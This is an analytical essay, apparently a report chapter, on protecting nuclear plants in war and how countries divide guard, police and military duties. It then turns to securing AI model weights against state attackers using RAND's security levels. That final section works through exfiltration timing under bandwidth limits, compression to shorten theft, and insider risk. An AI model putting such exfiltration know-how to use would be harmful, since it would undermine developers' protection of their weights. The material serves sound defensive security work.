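Such failures have become much more frequent. The IAEA's *Update 333* reports the plant's twelfth complete loss of outside power on 13 December 2025, after almost four years of war. The 28th came on 25 November 2026. The average interval therefore fell from about four months to about three weeks.

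*IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of an IAEA statement, describes the plant's most recent loss of external power. Four of its 19 emergency generators started automatically, and staff switched off two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days.

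Power cuts at this plant have lasted longer than ten days. One that began in September 2025 had lasted four weeks when repairs started, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025). The plant spent nearly three more weeks on its generators in August and September 2026. *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026), an article in the independent Russian outlet The Insider, reports that the IAEA had heard of no new diesel deliveries since March. It adds that the plant no longer starts all its available generators automatically in an outage, so staff have to start the others themselves.

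Repairs depend on the consent of both armies. The IAEA had arranged eight local ceasefires by October 2026, mostly so that engineers could reach damaged lines and substations, and was negotiating a ninth in November. Within weeks, fighting destroyed the equipment repaired under the eighth. These ceasefires are still the most useful protection any outside body has given the plant, and no operator could have negotiated one alone.

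### Damage without an assault

An army can endanger a nuclear plant by attacking the electrical grid outside it. According to the IAEA's *Update 339*, attacks on Ukraine's grid in early 2026 set off a series of line failures. One reactor shut down automatically, other plants had to reduce power, and the Chernobyl site lost all outside electricity. The IAEA's *Update 334* describes similar reductions at the Khmelnytskyy and Rivne plants after attacks affected several substations. Those plants were under Ukrainian control, with their guards and fences intact, but their operators could not have protected substations elsewhere on the grid.

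On 14 February 2025, a drone hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Ukraine said it was a Russian drone with a high-explosive warhead, which Russia denied. Long-range drones of this type cost tens of thousands of dollars, while the shelter cost about €1.5 billion. Its designers had planned for tornadoes but not explosives. The drone made a hole in the roof and started fires inside the cladding that took firefighters about three weeks to put out. Radiation levels outside did not rise. In December 2025 the IAEA reported that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that the load-bearing structure had no permanent damage.

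In June 2025 Israel bombed several Iranian nuclear sites, including the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and the United States then bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA reported no increase in radiation outside the three sites. Iran had built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, about as much passive protection as any operator could arrange, and the United States attacked it with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets.

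### What the law of war protects

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. The prohibition applies even if the station is a military objective, and the same test applies to other military objectives at or near the station.

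The special protection ends if the station supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Even then, commanders must follow the ordinary rules on protecting civilians. A country should try to keep military targets away from a station, but it may place weapons there solely to defend it.

Article 56 would not have settled every case described here. It covers only "nuclear electrical generating stations", which excludes Iran's enrichment plants and the shelter over the Chernobyl reactor destroyed in 1986. Its protection of targets near a station would probably not extend to a substation a hundred kilometres away, even if the reactor depends on it. The article also does not forbid an army to occupy a station it has captured without a dangerous attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol,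 but the United States, Israel and Iran are not.

The IAEA's seven pillars deal with more of what a plant needs. Rafael Grossi, its director general, set them out in March 2022, drawing on existing safety and security guidance. They call for:

1. physically intact facilities
2. safety and security systems that work at all times
3. staff who can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure
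4. secure power from the grid
5. uninterrupted supplies and transport
6. effective radiation monitoring and emergency preparations
7. reliable communication with the regulator and others

The list describes well how a plant can become dangerous while its reactors remain undamaged. At Zaporizhzhia the fourth and fifth pillars have failed together, since the plant keeps losing grid power and cannot count on diesel to replace it. The third is in no better condition, because staff work under an occupying force. A drone killed one of them on 9 November 2026, according to The Insider.

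But the pillars create no new legal duty, and the IAEA has no soldiers to enforce them. Its inspectors can report that a power line is down and ask both sides to let engineers repair it. This helps, as the ceasefires show, but only when each side has some reason to agree.

### When the state cannot do its part

An attack by an army is, in principle, the clearest case of a threat that the state must handle because the operator cannot. Ukraine accepted that responsibility and put soldiers at the plant, but still lost control of it. Russia then took over operating and guarding the plant its army had attacked. The rule that the state must defend against the strongest attackers assumes that only one state is involved, that it wants to protect the plant and that it is strong enough to do so.

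The role still has value when that assumption fails. Ukraine could still complain to other governments, ask for air defences and take part in talks about repairs, all of which it could do better than a company. But the role only determines who should act, not whether the plant will be safe. A government planning in peacetime should ask what happens if its forces lose, just as it does for the guards.

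Giving operators heavier weapons would be a poor response to such attacks. A few dozen more guards with anti-tank missiles might have delayed the Russian column at Zaporizhzhia, but they would have been fighting beside six reactors. Civilian guards who take a direct part in hostilities also lose their legal protection from attack while they do so.

Operators can do more to make a plant survive capture or isolation. Shutting down early helps a great deal. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 200 just after shutdown, but only about 15 a day later. If the reactors stop when an army is still a day away, the staff have much more time to restore cooling after a power cut. An early shutdown also takes electricity from the country when it may need it most, so the government should decide in advance who can order one.

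Providing fuel for the generators is simpler. A plant with 30 days of diesel could have kept them running through the four weeks before repairs began at Zaporizhzhia in 2025. The extra tanks would need protection from fire and attack, and an occupying army could still empty them, but they would also help after an earthquake or a long grid failure. A regulator could require this stock as a licence condition without predicting which army might attack or whether the state's forces could stop it.

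## How countries share the work among guards, police and soldiers

A government that accepts responsibility for stopping the stronger attackers still has to decide where to station its forces, who will command them and who will pay for them. Britain and France station armed police or gendarmes at civil nuclear sites all year round and charge the operators for them. German operators employ armed guards, who are supposed to delay attackers until the police arrive. Japanese operators' guards have no firearms, so armed police stand watch at the plants. The United States relies on private guards at commercial reactors. Its Department of Energy (DOE) also relies on contractors' employees to guard material for nuclear weapons, but arms them much more heavily.

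The French row of the table covers only the power plants of EDF, the national electricity company.

| | Who sets the threat? | Who is armed on site? | Who commands in an attack? | Who comes from outside? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Government | Civil Nuclear Constabulary | Constabulary at first, then as agreed with local police | Local police | Mainly operators |
| France | Prime minister | Gendarmes | Gendarmerie, under the prefect | More gendarmes, including an elite unit | EDF, for the gendarmes on site |
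| Germany | Federal and state authorities | Operator's guards | Police, once they arrive | State police | Operator for guards, taxpayers for police |
| Japan | Nuclear regulator | Police | Police | More police, the coast guard, soldiers if ordered | Operator for guards, taxpayers for police |
| US weapons material | DOE | Contractors' guards | Guards' commanders at first | Police and federal agencies | Federal government |
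| US commercial reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Operator's guards | Plant's managers at first | Police and federal agencies | Operator |

### Who sets the threat

In every row of the table, public officials describe the attackers and keep the details secret. The French prime minister approves a classified directive for the nuclear industry. In it, officials define a "reference threat", the French version of a design basis threat (DBT), according to a report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, on the 2015 budget.

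British operators also have to design and test their defences against a DBT. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants them to follow threat intelligence too, in case a danger appears that the DBT does not yet include. Operators therefore have a modest duty to notice threats beyond the DBT, even those the government would have to deal with.

German officials call their DBT "load assumptions" (*Lastannahmen*), a term engineers use for the weight of snow a roof must bear. The operator's walls, alarms and guards must delay the assumed attackers, and the police must defeat them. Officials plan both duties together, using the same description of the attackers, in an "integrated security and protection concept". Kirkham and Kuperman similarly want the American government to supply any security that a private operator would need to meet their uniform DBT but could not provide itself.

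A neighbour challenged those assumptions in court after a German federal agency licensed a spent-fuel store beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, north-west of Hamburg, in 2003. Germany's highest administrative court held in 2008 that people living near such a store could ask judges to check its protection against terrorists. In 2013 a court in Schleswig struck down the licence, ruling that officials had not properly examined the deliberate crash of an Airbus A380 or an attack with modern armour-piercing weapons. The officials had kept some of their evidence secret, and the judges would not take it on trust.

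Judge Thomas had complained about the same problem in his dissent on the American DBT. But the German case also shows the limits of what a court can do. The neighbours won, and the judgment, which became final in 2015, left the building that held the fuel casks without a valid licence. The fuel had nowhere else to go, so the regional regulator ordered that it stay there.

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to put the integrated concept into law and make the executive responsible for judging the threat and the protection it requires, leaving courts a narrower review. There is a good argument for this, since judges have no intelligence service and cannot easily tell whether a particular missile is a realistic danger. But the government also decides what its own police must be ready for, so it benefits if the assumed attackers are weak. Letting a few judges with security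 clearance read the secret files would preserve some outside check without revealing to attackers what they would need to defeat the defences.

### Who is armed on site

The American test of what a private guard force can reasonably do would give a very different result in Japan, where the law lets security guards carry batons but not guns. If Japan's regulator limited the design basis threat to attackers those guards could defeat, it would have to leave out almost anyone with a rifle. Instead, police squads with submachine guns and armoured vehicles guard the plants day and night, and coast guard vessels patrol offshore.

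Britain has a dedicated police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, that protects nuclear sites and escorts shipments, once as far as Japan. It had more than 1,800 officers and staff in March 2026, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). If attackers seize material or a building, the Constabulary must recover it. Its officers have police powers within five kilometres of a site and can pursue a suspected thief of nuclear material anywhere in Great Britain, whereas a private guard would have little legal authority beyond the site.

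Less sensitive British sites have no Constabulary officers, so the local police may be the first armed people to arrive. At both kinds of site, unarmed civilian guards do much of the ordinary work. The operator employs them directly or hires them from a contractor.

In France, 882 gendarmes were stationed at EDF's 19 power plants and one closed reactor in 2013. Gendarmes have military status but do police work. Each site has about 40 to 50 of them, depending on its area and number of reactors. If it takes five people to keep one on duty day and night, about nine are on duty at a time, close to the minimum of ten armed responders at an American plant. By using gendarmes, France gets a force with police powers, common training and a direct connection to the units that would reinforce it, but not a much larger one.

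Anti-nuclear campaigners have sometimes climbed the fences at French plants, and critics have asked why the gendarmes did not catch them sooner. According to the report to the Assemblée nationale, gendarmes treat every intrusion as a possible terrorist attack. They gather around the most important equipment first and arrest the intruders only when they are sure it is safe. This is sensible because apparent protesters may be a diversion for attackers with explosives. The time gendarmes take to make an arrest is therefore a poor measure of how well they would protect a reactor.

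### The guards at American weapons sites

American contractors have protected nuclear weapons material for decades, so private employment does not itself limit what guards can do. The Atomic Energy Act allows the DOE to let contractors' employees carry firearms and make arrests at its sites. In 2006 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California equipped its guards, who worked for the laboratory's contractor rather than the federal government, with six-barrelled machine guns that fire thousands of rounds a minute.

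The DOE also asks more of guards. It has required them to keep attackers from reaching weapons, or the most dangerous material in transit, at all. For material at a fixed site, guards have had to stop attackers before they have time to do anything harmful with it, and a force must be ready to recover anything stolen.

Some of this difference reflects the stakes, since a stolen weapon could do far more harm than a damaged reactor. A fairer comparison is with the two private factories that make naval reactor fuel under NRC licences. Kirkham and Kuperman cite an estimate that the factories process about two tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office compared the rules for such material and found that the DOE required its sites to defend against a more demanding threat than the NRC did. Both kinds of site had privately employed guards and held uranium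 that thieves could make into a bomb.

NRC and DOE sites differed in what the law allowed and who paid. The NRC gained the power to authorise heavier weapons in 2005 but did not finish a general rule for using it until 2023. The DOE had been arming its contractors heavily throughout that time. It also pays its contractors from the federal budget, while a fuel company has to recover the cost from its customers.

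Money limits the DOE too, because a government that pays for its own defences has the same reason as a company to plan for a smaller attacking force. The DOE revised its DBT four times between 2003 and 2008, and the last version, under a new name, reportedly described a smaller and less capable group of attackers.

Private security forces differ widely in their weapons and powers. That does not mean a power company should have machine guns, since most weapons sites are large federal reservations where a stray bullet is less likely to hit a passer-by, and a government department supervises the guards directly. But when a regulator says that private guards cannot defend against some attacker, it should also say which legal powers or budget they would need, and why the government will not provide them.

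### Who commands

The NRC opposed federal guards partly because they would divide command inside a plant. France has accepted divided command and written rules for it. On an ordinary day, the gendarmes at a plant belong to the local gendarmerie but work under the plant director's authority. EDF counts them as service providers, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

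During an attack, the prefect, who represents the national government in the area, takes overall authority, and the local gendarmerie commander directs all the gendarmes in and around the plant. The gendarmes on site try to defeat the attackers or, if they cannot, to pin them down. Other gendarmes who enter the plant come under the commander of the unit already there. If the attack is serious enough, the GIGN, the gendarmerie's elite intervention unit, is brought in and takes command of everyone fighting inside as soon as it arrives.

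This handover is well designed because command passes when a particular unit arrives, so nobody has to work out during the attack whether it exceeds the DBT. It works best if the arriving unit knows the plant, so the GIGN trains the gendarmes at each site and runs exercises there. But under the rules, the people fighting and the people running the reactor still answer to different authorities. The plant director and the prefect need to agree in advance who can shut down the reactor or send engineers into a building.

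ONR's *Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) Response Force* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes the British arrangements. The operator has to show in its security plan that the Constabulary can help it achieve the required protection, but it cannot decide alone how many officers the site needs. It should agree the number with the Constabulary. If they cannot agree, the Constabulary's deputy chief constable and a director at the regulator decide it together.

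The operator must then check that the agreed number of trained officers is present and report any shortfall to the regulator, but it cannot command the officers. The Constabulary should normally get the regulator's approval before changing its work at a site in a way that might weaken the protection. In an emergency, the chief constable or an officer acting for him can make such a change at once.

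A British operator is legally responsible for a security plan that depends on police officers it cannot command. The advantage is that somebody at each site has a duty to count the officers and tell the regulator when there are too few, and the regulator can enforce that duty because the operator holds a licence. The American arrangement for police who come from outside the site has no equivalent.

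### Who comes from outside

Stationing state forces at a plant reduces the problem of response times but doesn't end it. The French gendarmes may only be able to pin attackers down, so other forces have to come and defeat them. Regional gendarmerie units can reinforce the gendarmes at the plant before the arrival of the GIGN, which can use military helicopters on permanent alert. In 2016 the government also created a specialised command for nuclear security. Its task is to improve the response of state forces at civil sites, as Theatrum Belli's *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans* explains.

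ONR's *Local Police Operations Support to the Dutyholder* (2024) tells inspectors to ask whether the local police response in a site's plan is realistic, and whether the police and the site train together. ONR can put these questions only to the operator, and a chief constable who sends too few officers does not breach any condition of a nuclear licence.

British nuclear police may also have to leave their sites. Under an agreement called Operation Temperer, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary can send officers to any police force in England and Wales after a major incident, and it provides more than 60% of the extra armed officers that Britain can call on in an emergency. After terrorist attacks in 2017, soldiers stood in for its officers at some nuclear sites. A terrorist group might therefore attack a city first to draw police away from a nuclear site. ONR says requests for officers should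 not take a site below the minimum in its security plan, but a plan that just meets the minimum leaves nothing spare for an attack beyond the DBT.

Sometimes the state's own law prevents it from helping. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. German fighter pilots can still intercept such an aircraft and try to force it to land. If they fail, only the strength of the building and emergency crews can limit the harm, which makes the Brunsbüttel judges' interest in the A380 easier to understand.

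Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority was unusually frank about attacks by another country. In March 2022, days after Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, its chair at the time, Toyoshi Fuketa, told parliament that the authority's reviews of nuclear plants did not assume such an attack. He also said he did not think a plant's existing equipment could prevent a release of radioactive material if one happened.

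This statement was about what the authority asks of operators, and it did not mean that Japan had no plans. The government can order its armed forces to help, and they have held joint exercises with the police at nuclear plants since 2012. A 2004 civil protection law also allows the regulator to order reactors to shut down during an armed attack. But Fuketa made clear that when a regulator describes a threat as the state's responsibility, it has not checked whether the state can meet that threat.

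### Who pays

EDF repays the whole cost of the gendarmes at its plants, including their pensions and its share of their barracks. In 2013 the bill was €74.7 million, or about €85,000 for each gendarme. Of the total, €57.1 million went on pay.

The British Constabulary spent £178.7 million in the year to March 2026, and operators supplied most of its income. The figures can't fairly be used to judge which country gets better value, because they are twelve years apart and the British total includes headquarters, firearms training and, since April 2025, guarding four sites outside the nuclear industry.

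Charging the operator does not always move the cost away from taxpayers. *Armed Police* (2025), a page by the anti-nuclear group CND Salisbury, reprints a British minister's answer to Parliament on the charges for 2024/25. Nuclear energy companies paid £57.9 million, other nuclear sites £6 million, and waste and decommissioning sites £80.4 million. Most of the waste and decommissioning sites belong to a public body that relies heavily on government money. Similarly, the French state owned most of EDF in 2013 and now owns all of it.

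Charging operators for policing includes the cost of protection in the price of nuclear electricity, which buyers can compare with the price of wind or gas. It also gives operators a financial reason to keep the force small. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority agrees policing requirements with the operators, which it calls customers, and lists pressure on their budgets among its main financial risks. A regulator that approves the number of officers, as in Britain, can stop cost-cutting from weakening the defence.

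In Germany and Japan, the operator pays for its guards and the public pays for the police. An operator could therefore save money by building a weaker wall and leaving more work to the police, unless the regulator refused to approve the wall.

A government can station its own forces permanently at a private site and bill the company, as Britain and France do. It can also keep those forces elsewhere at public expense, or let a contractor's employees do work that other countries give to the police. Under any of these arrangements, the state can be described as responsible for defending against the strongest attackers, so an operator can learn very little from that description alone about what will happen in such an attack.

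### How well the arrangements work

Almost no public evidence shows which country's arrangement works best. The French report to the Assemblée nationale says that differences between countries and official secrecy make detailed comparison difficult. It adds that an IAEA team that France invited to the Gravelines plant in 2011 praised the French model. Such a visit can find weaknesses in a country's rules and equipment, but it does not test how well the gendarmes would fight off an attack.

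The French government brought in specialised gendarmes at another nuclear site because the previous defences were designed mainly against theft and took too little account of terrorism, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. This is evidence that guards who suit one threat may be wrong for another, though it is little guide to how well the gendarmes would do against a large force.

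Exercises provide some direct evidence. The British regulator graded all the Constabulary's evaluated exercises "Adequate" in 2025/26, but the annual report does not say how many attackers the officers faced or how close the officers came to losing. In France, the GIGN trains the gendarmes at the plants, approves their specialised equipment and evaluates them, so it is partly assessing its own work. The energy ministry runs a separate security exercise every 12 to 18 months, which is a better check.

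In the best-known security failure at an American weapons site, three peace activists, one an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in July 2012. They painted slogans on the outside wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium before a guard confronted them. The DOE's inspector general found that a camera covering the area had been broken for months and that guards had become used to false alarms. These problems had little to do with how the guards were armed or who employed them. One contractor maintained the cameras and another employed the guards.

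## What it takes to protect model weights from a state

A nuclear plant's design basis threat (DBT) describes attackers by their numbers, weapons and vehicles. A foreign intelligence service that wants an AI model's weights may need no weapons, so specialists usually describe it by the people, time and money it can commit. Their scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five grades of attacker and five matching levels of defence. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the highest level of defence. Engineers have since drafted a standard for that level, but parts of it depend on research that may not succeed.

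### Five grades of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers (companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time) and six government specialists in national security. It used the interviews and published evidence to list 38 ways someone might steal weights. It included most of them because attackers had already used them somewhere, and a few because experts thought them likely or knew of secret operations that had used them.

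The attack routes fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing employees' credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, eavesdropping on networks and equipment, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribing, coercing or planting employees. The list includes armed break-in and military takeover, so a data centre faces some of the same threats as a nuclear plant.

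RAND grades attackers by "operational capacity", or OC. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come to roughly this:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Opportunistic hacker |
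| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

OC3 also includes disloyal employees, who have far less money than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

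The budgets understate what states can do. An intelligence agency has usually paid for its hacking tools already, so using them on one more target costs little. It can also intercept communications and give its officers legal cover, which a criminal gang could not buy with the same $10 million.

States can also keep trying. RAND estimates that the most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a developer's defences gave each operation only a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts by states would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

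A government could use these grades to write a DBT for developers, for example by making them responsible for defending against attackers up to OC3. RAND did not propose this. It left government action outside its scope and presented the levels as a way to judge what a given set of defences could achieve.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level (SL) should stop attackers of the grade with the same number. RAND's researchers asked experts how feasible each attack route was for each grade. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

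| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with more than a password, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Less direct access to weights, a programme against disloyal staff, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

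Eight of the 38 routes were feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a company could be well defended against criminals without ever having considered those eight routes.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. The company makes critical hardware and software itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It inspects devices routinely and disables most communication at the hardware level. If an important system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if this prolongs the outage. SL5 calls for eight layers of security because attackers at this level may know of several software flaws that nobody else has found.

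Even all this would not guarantee success. RAND says lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that some of the work might take years and that completing it would probably require help from the national security community.

Jeffrey Ladish gave a more specific estimate in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), saying that RAND's work suggested some of the necessary research might take as long as five years. Ladish used to work on Anthropic's security team and directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. He was speaking before RAND published its full report, and did not know whether the estimate was right.

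The scale is much less certain at the top than at the bottom. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that met every SL5 requirement would have followed the best available advice, but there is no known record of SL5 systems defeating OC5 attackers.

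### From a list of measures to a building

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into engineering requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. The first draft, published in March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

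The draft describes an isolated network for developing and running the most sensitive models. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the computers that need direct access to them. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot try out new programs there. Less trusted experiments run elsewhere on the isolated network.

The rooms follow American government rules for places that hold secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, where safety codes permit, no windows. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or fifteen if it is locked away. Like a nuclear operator, a developer would therefore face a race between intruders and guards, although most spies would try to avoid entering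 the building.

The chips are harder to secure. A developer can encrypt weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them to use them, because methods of computing with encrypted weights are not yet practical at the necessary scale, according to a paper on confidential inference by the AI company Anthropic. "Confidential computing" keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack.

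They list other unsolved problems. Training data from outside may contain hidden material meant to sabotage a model, and no known method reliably detects such material when a sophisticated attacker has planted it. It is also unclear whether encryption could protect a long-distance link between enclaves. If it could not, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

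RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It says engineers could use proven technologies to build an SL5 data centre today that only runs trained models. The centre would have fixed software and few data connections, and few people would have access to it. Links that can physically carry data in only one direction would help separate its parts. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

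This partly revises the 2024 judgement. An SL5 building now looks feasible for a finished model with few users, but RAND is still recommending detailed design and prototypes, so nobody has yet tested the claim by building one or subjecting it to a serious attack. Such a building would also do little for researchers who need to change a model every day.

### What a developer can do alone

A developer can reduce the number of copies of its weights without a new building. RAND considers it essential to gather them on a small number of monitored systems, because an attacker could steal a forgotten copy from a poorly defended server, however well the others are defended. Fewer copies also mean fewer places to guard. Limiting copies is harder for a popular service, which may need the weights in many data centres.

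Reducing the number of people with direct access helps too. If each person has a one in a thousand chance each year of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 2% with 20. Requiring two people to approve any sensitive action lowers the risk further, since a spy would have to recruit both.

Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access to them was in the low tens. Others considered so low a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. They send questions or instructions through a restricted program, which returns results but never the weights. The developer can write this program itself, but then has to defend it against hackers.

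Isolated hardware costs more, but it is also largely within a company's power. A developer can buy separate computers, remove their wireless equipment and disconnect them from the internet. It is harder for a developer to make sure that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. A developer can fit hardware that restricts how fast data leaves the computers holding them. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so a thief who used the whole connection would need the following times:

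| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the file |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years |

A limit of 10 megabits per second delays the theft but does not prevent it. Someone still has to detect it within 18.5 days and stop it. An engineer can disconnect a cable in less time than a police team takes to reach its vehicles, but detection is the weak point. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief who used only half the available capacity would need 37 days, but would be harder to distinguish from ordinary users.

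With a limit of 100 kilobits per second, detection matters much less, because a thief would need five years to copy the model, which would by then be badly outdated. Thiergart and colleagues want such limits, which would prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* similarly calculates that a much smaller model, with 70 billion weights at one byte each, would take more than three years to copy out at 5 kilobits per second.

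Thieves can shorten these times by compressing the weights. If they had enough control inside the enclave to round each two-byte weight to half a byte, the file would shrink to a quarter of its size. The model would lose some quality, but 18.5 days would become less than five, and 5.1 years would become about 15 months. Engineers should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing.

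Such a limit would interfere little with honest work that needs only text. At about six bytes a word, 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 2,000 words a second, so a hundred researchers could each receive 20 words a second, faster than they could read. The limit would be much more restrictive for researchers who needed images or detailed measurements of the model's internal activity, and they would have to do more of their analysis inside the enclave.

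But a limit on the volume of outgoing data cannot by itself protect a widely used public model, so the developer must also check what the data contains. Suppose a company's model sends its customers 700 billion words a day, which is about four terabytes, or twice the size of the weights. Even if 20 data centres shared the traffic equally, each would send out enough data to contain all the weights every ten days.

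This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about data limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The first view fits a model that a company uses only for its own research, and the second fits one with hundreds of millions of customers. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the most valuable models may be limited to internal research for a time.

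Limiting the data that can leave over a cable does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. The draft standard also allows staff to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, which gives them a legitimate way around the limit. Searches at the door and two-person control of those drives are therefore part of the same defence.

### Where private defences run out

The clearest gap is in vetting people. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with foreign spy agencies. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also note that the government has access to stronger network encryption equipment than ordinary companies can buy, and to a programme for trusted chip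 manufacturing.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would most improve AI security. The top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and the second was better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Protected hardware for weights was also in the top ten. A developer can pay for this hardware, but it needs the state for deterrence because it cannot credibly threaten a foreign government.

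Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to developers and governments. They disclose that the company could profit from several of their recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the paper's support for audits and mock attacks than to doubt its top priority, a national deterrence strategy, which Irregular does not sell.

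*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that companies are likely to spend too little on protection because they would not bear all the harm from a theft, which would also hurt other companies and the country's security. It adds that protection is cheaper to build into a new data centre than to fit afterwards, so delay could make SL5 more expensive.

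### Where developers stand

Public estimates of developers' security are rough. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He based this on his experience in the field, not an audit, and the guess is now old for an industry that has been hiring security staff quickly.

Later assessments do not suggest that developers have reached SL5. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation that found neither data centres nor developers were secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. IAPS says AI data centres are "not on track" to withstand advanced state attackers. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 also implies that its members still have much work to do.

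In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the draft standard, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. She did not say which models were involved, and she expected the practice to decline. RAND's SL2 measures include keeping weights only on servers, so a company that allowed an important model's weights on laptops would not fully meet the second level.

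These accounts are too vague to rank companies by, though some developers have publicly committed to defending against particular attackers. Developers have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses, but without an independent inspection outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's defences are strong or poor. The official standards are also unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, is a first draft that compares threats with existing protections and offers basic recommendations.

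### Attackers with AI

RAND's attacker grades depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, and AI can now do some of those people's work. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute found that recent progress on its hacking tasks was faster than the earlier trend.

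Suppose a model could break into a company through one of its software suppliers in three attempts out of ten. A criminal group could have it try one supplier after another, and would need few experts of its own. Ten criminals with enough AI agents might manage technical work that once took 100 people at an agency. They would still lack the agency's wiretaps, legal protection and long-placed informants, so AI would give an OC3 group only some of OC4's abilities.

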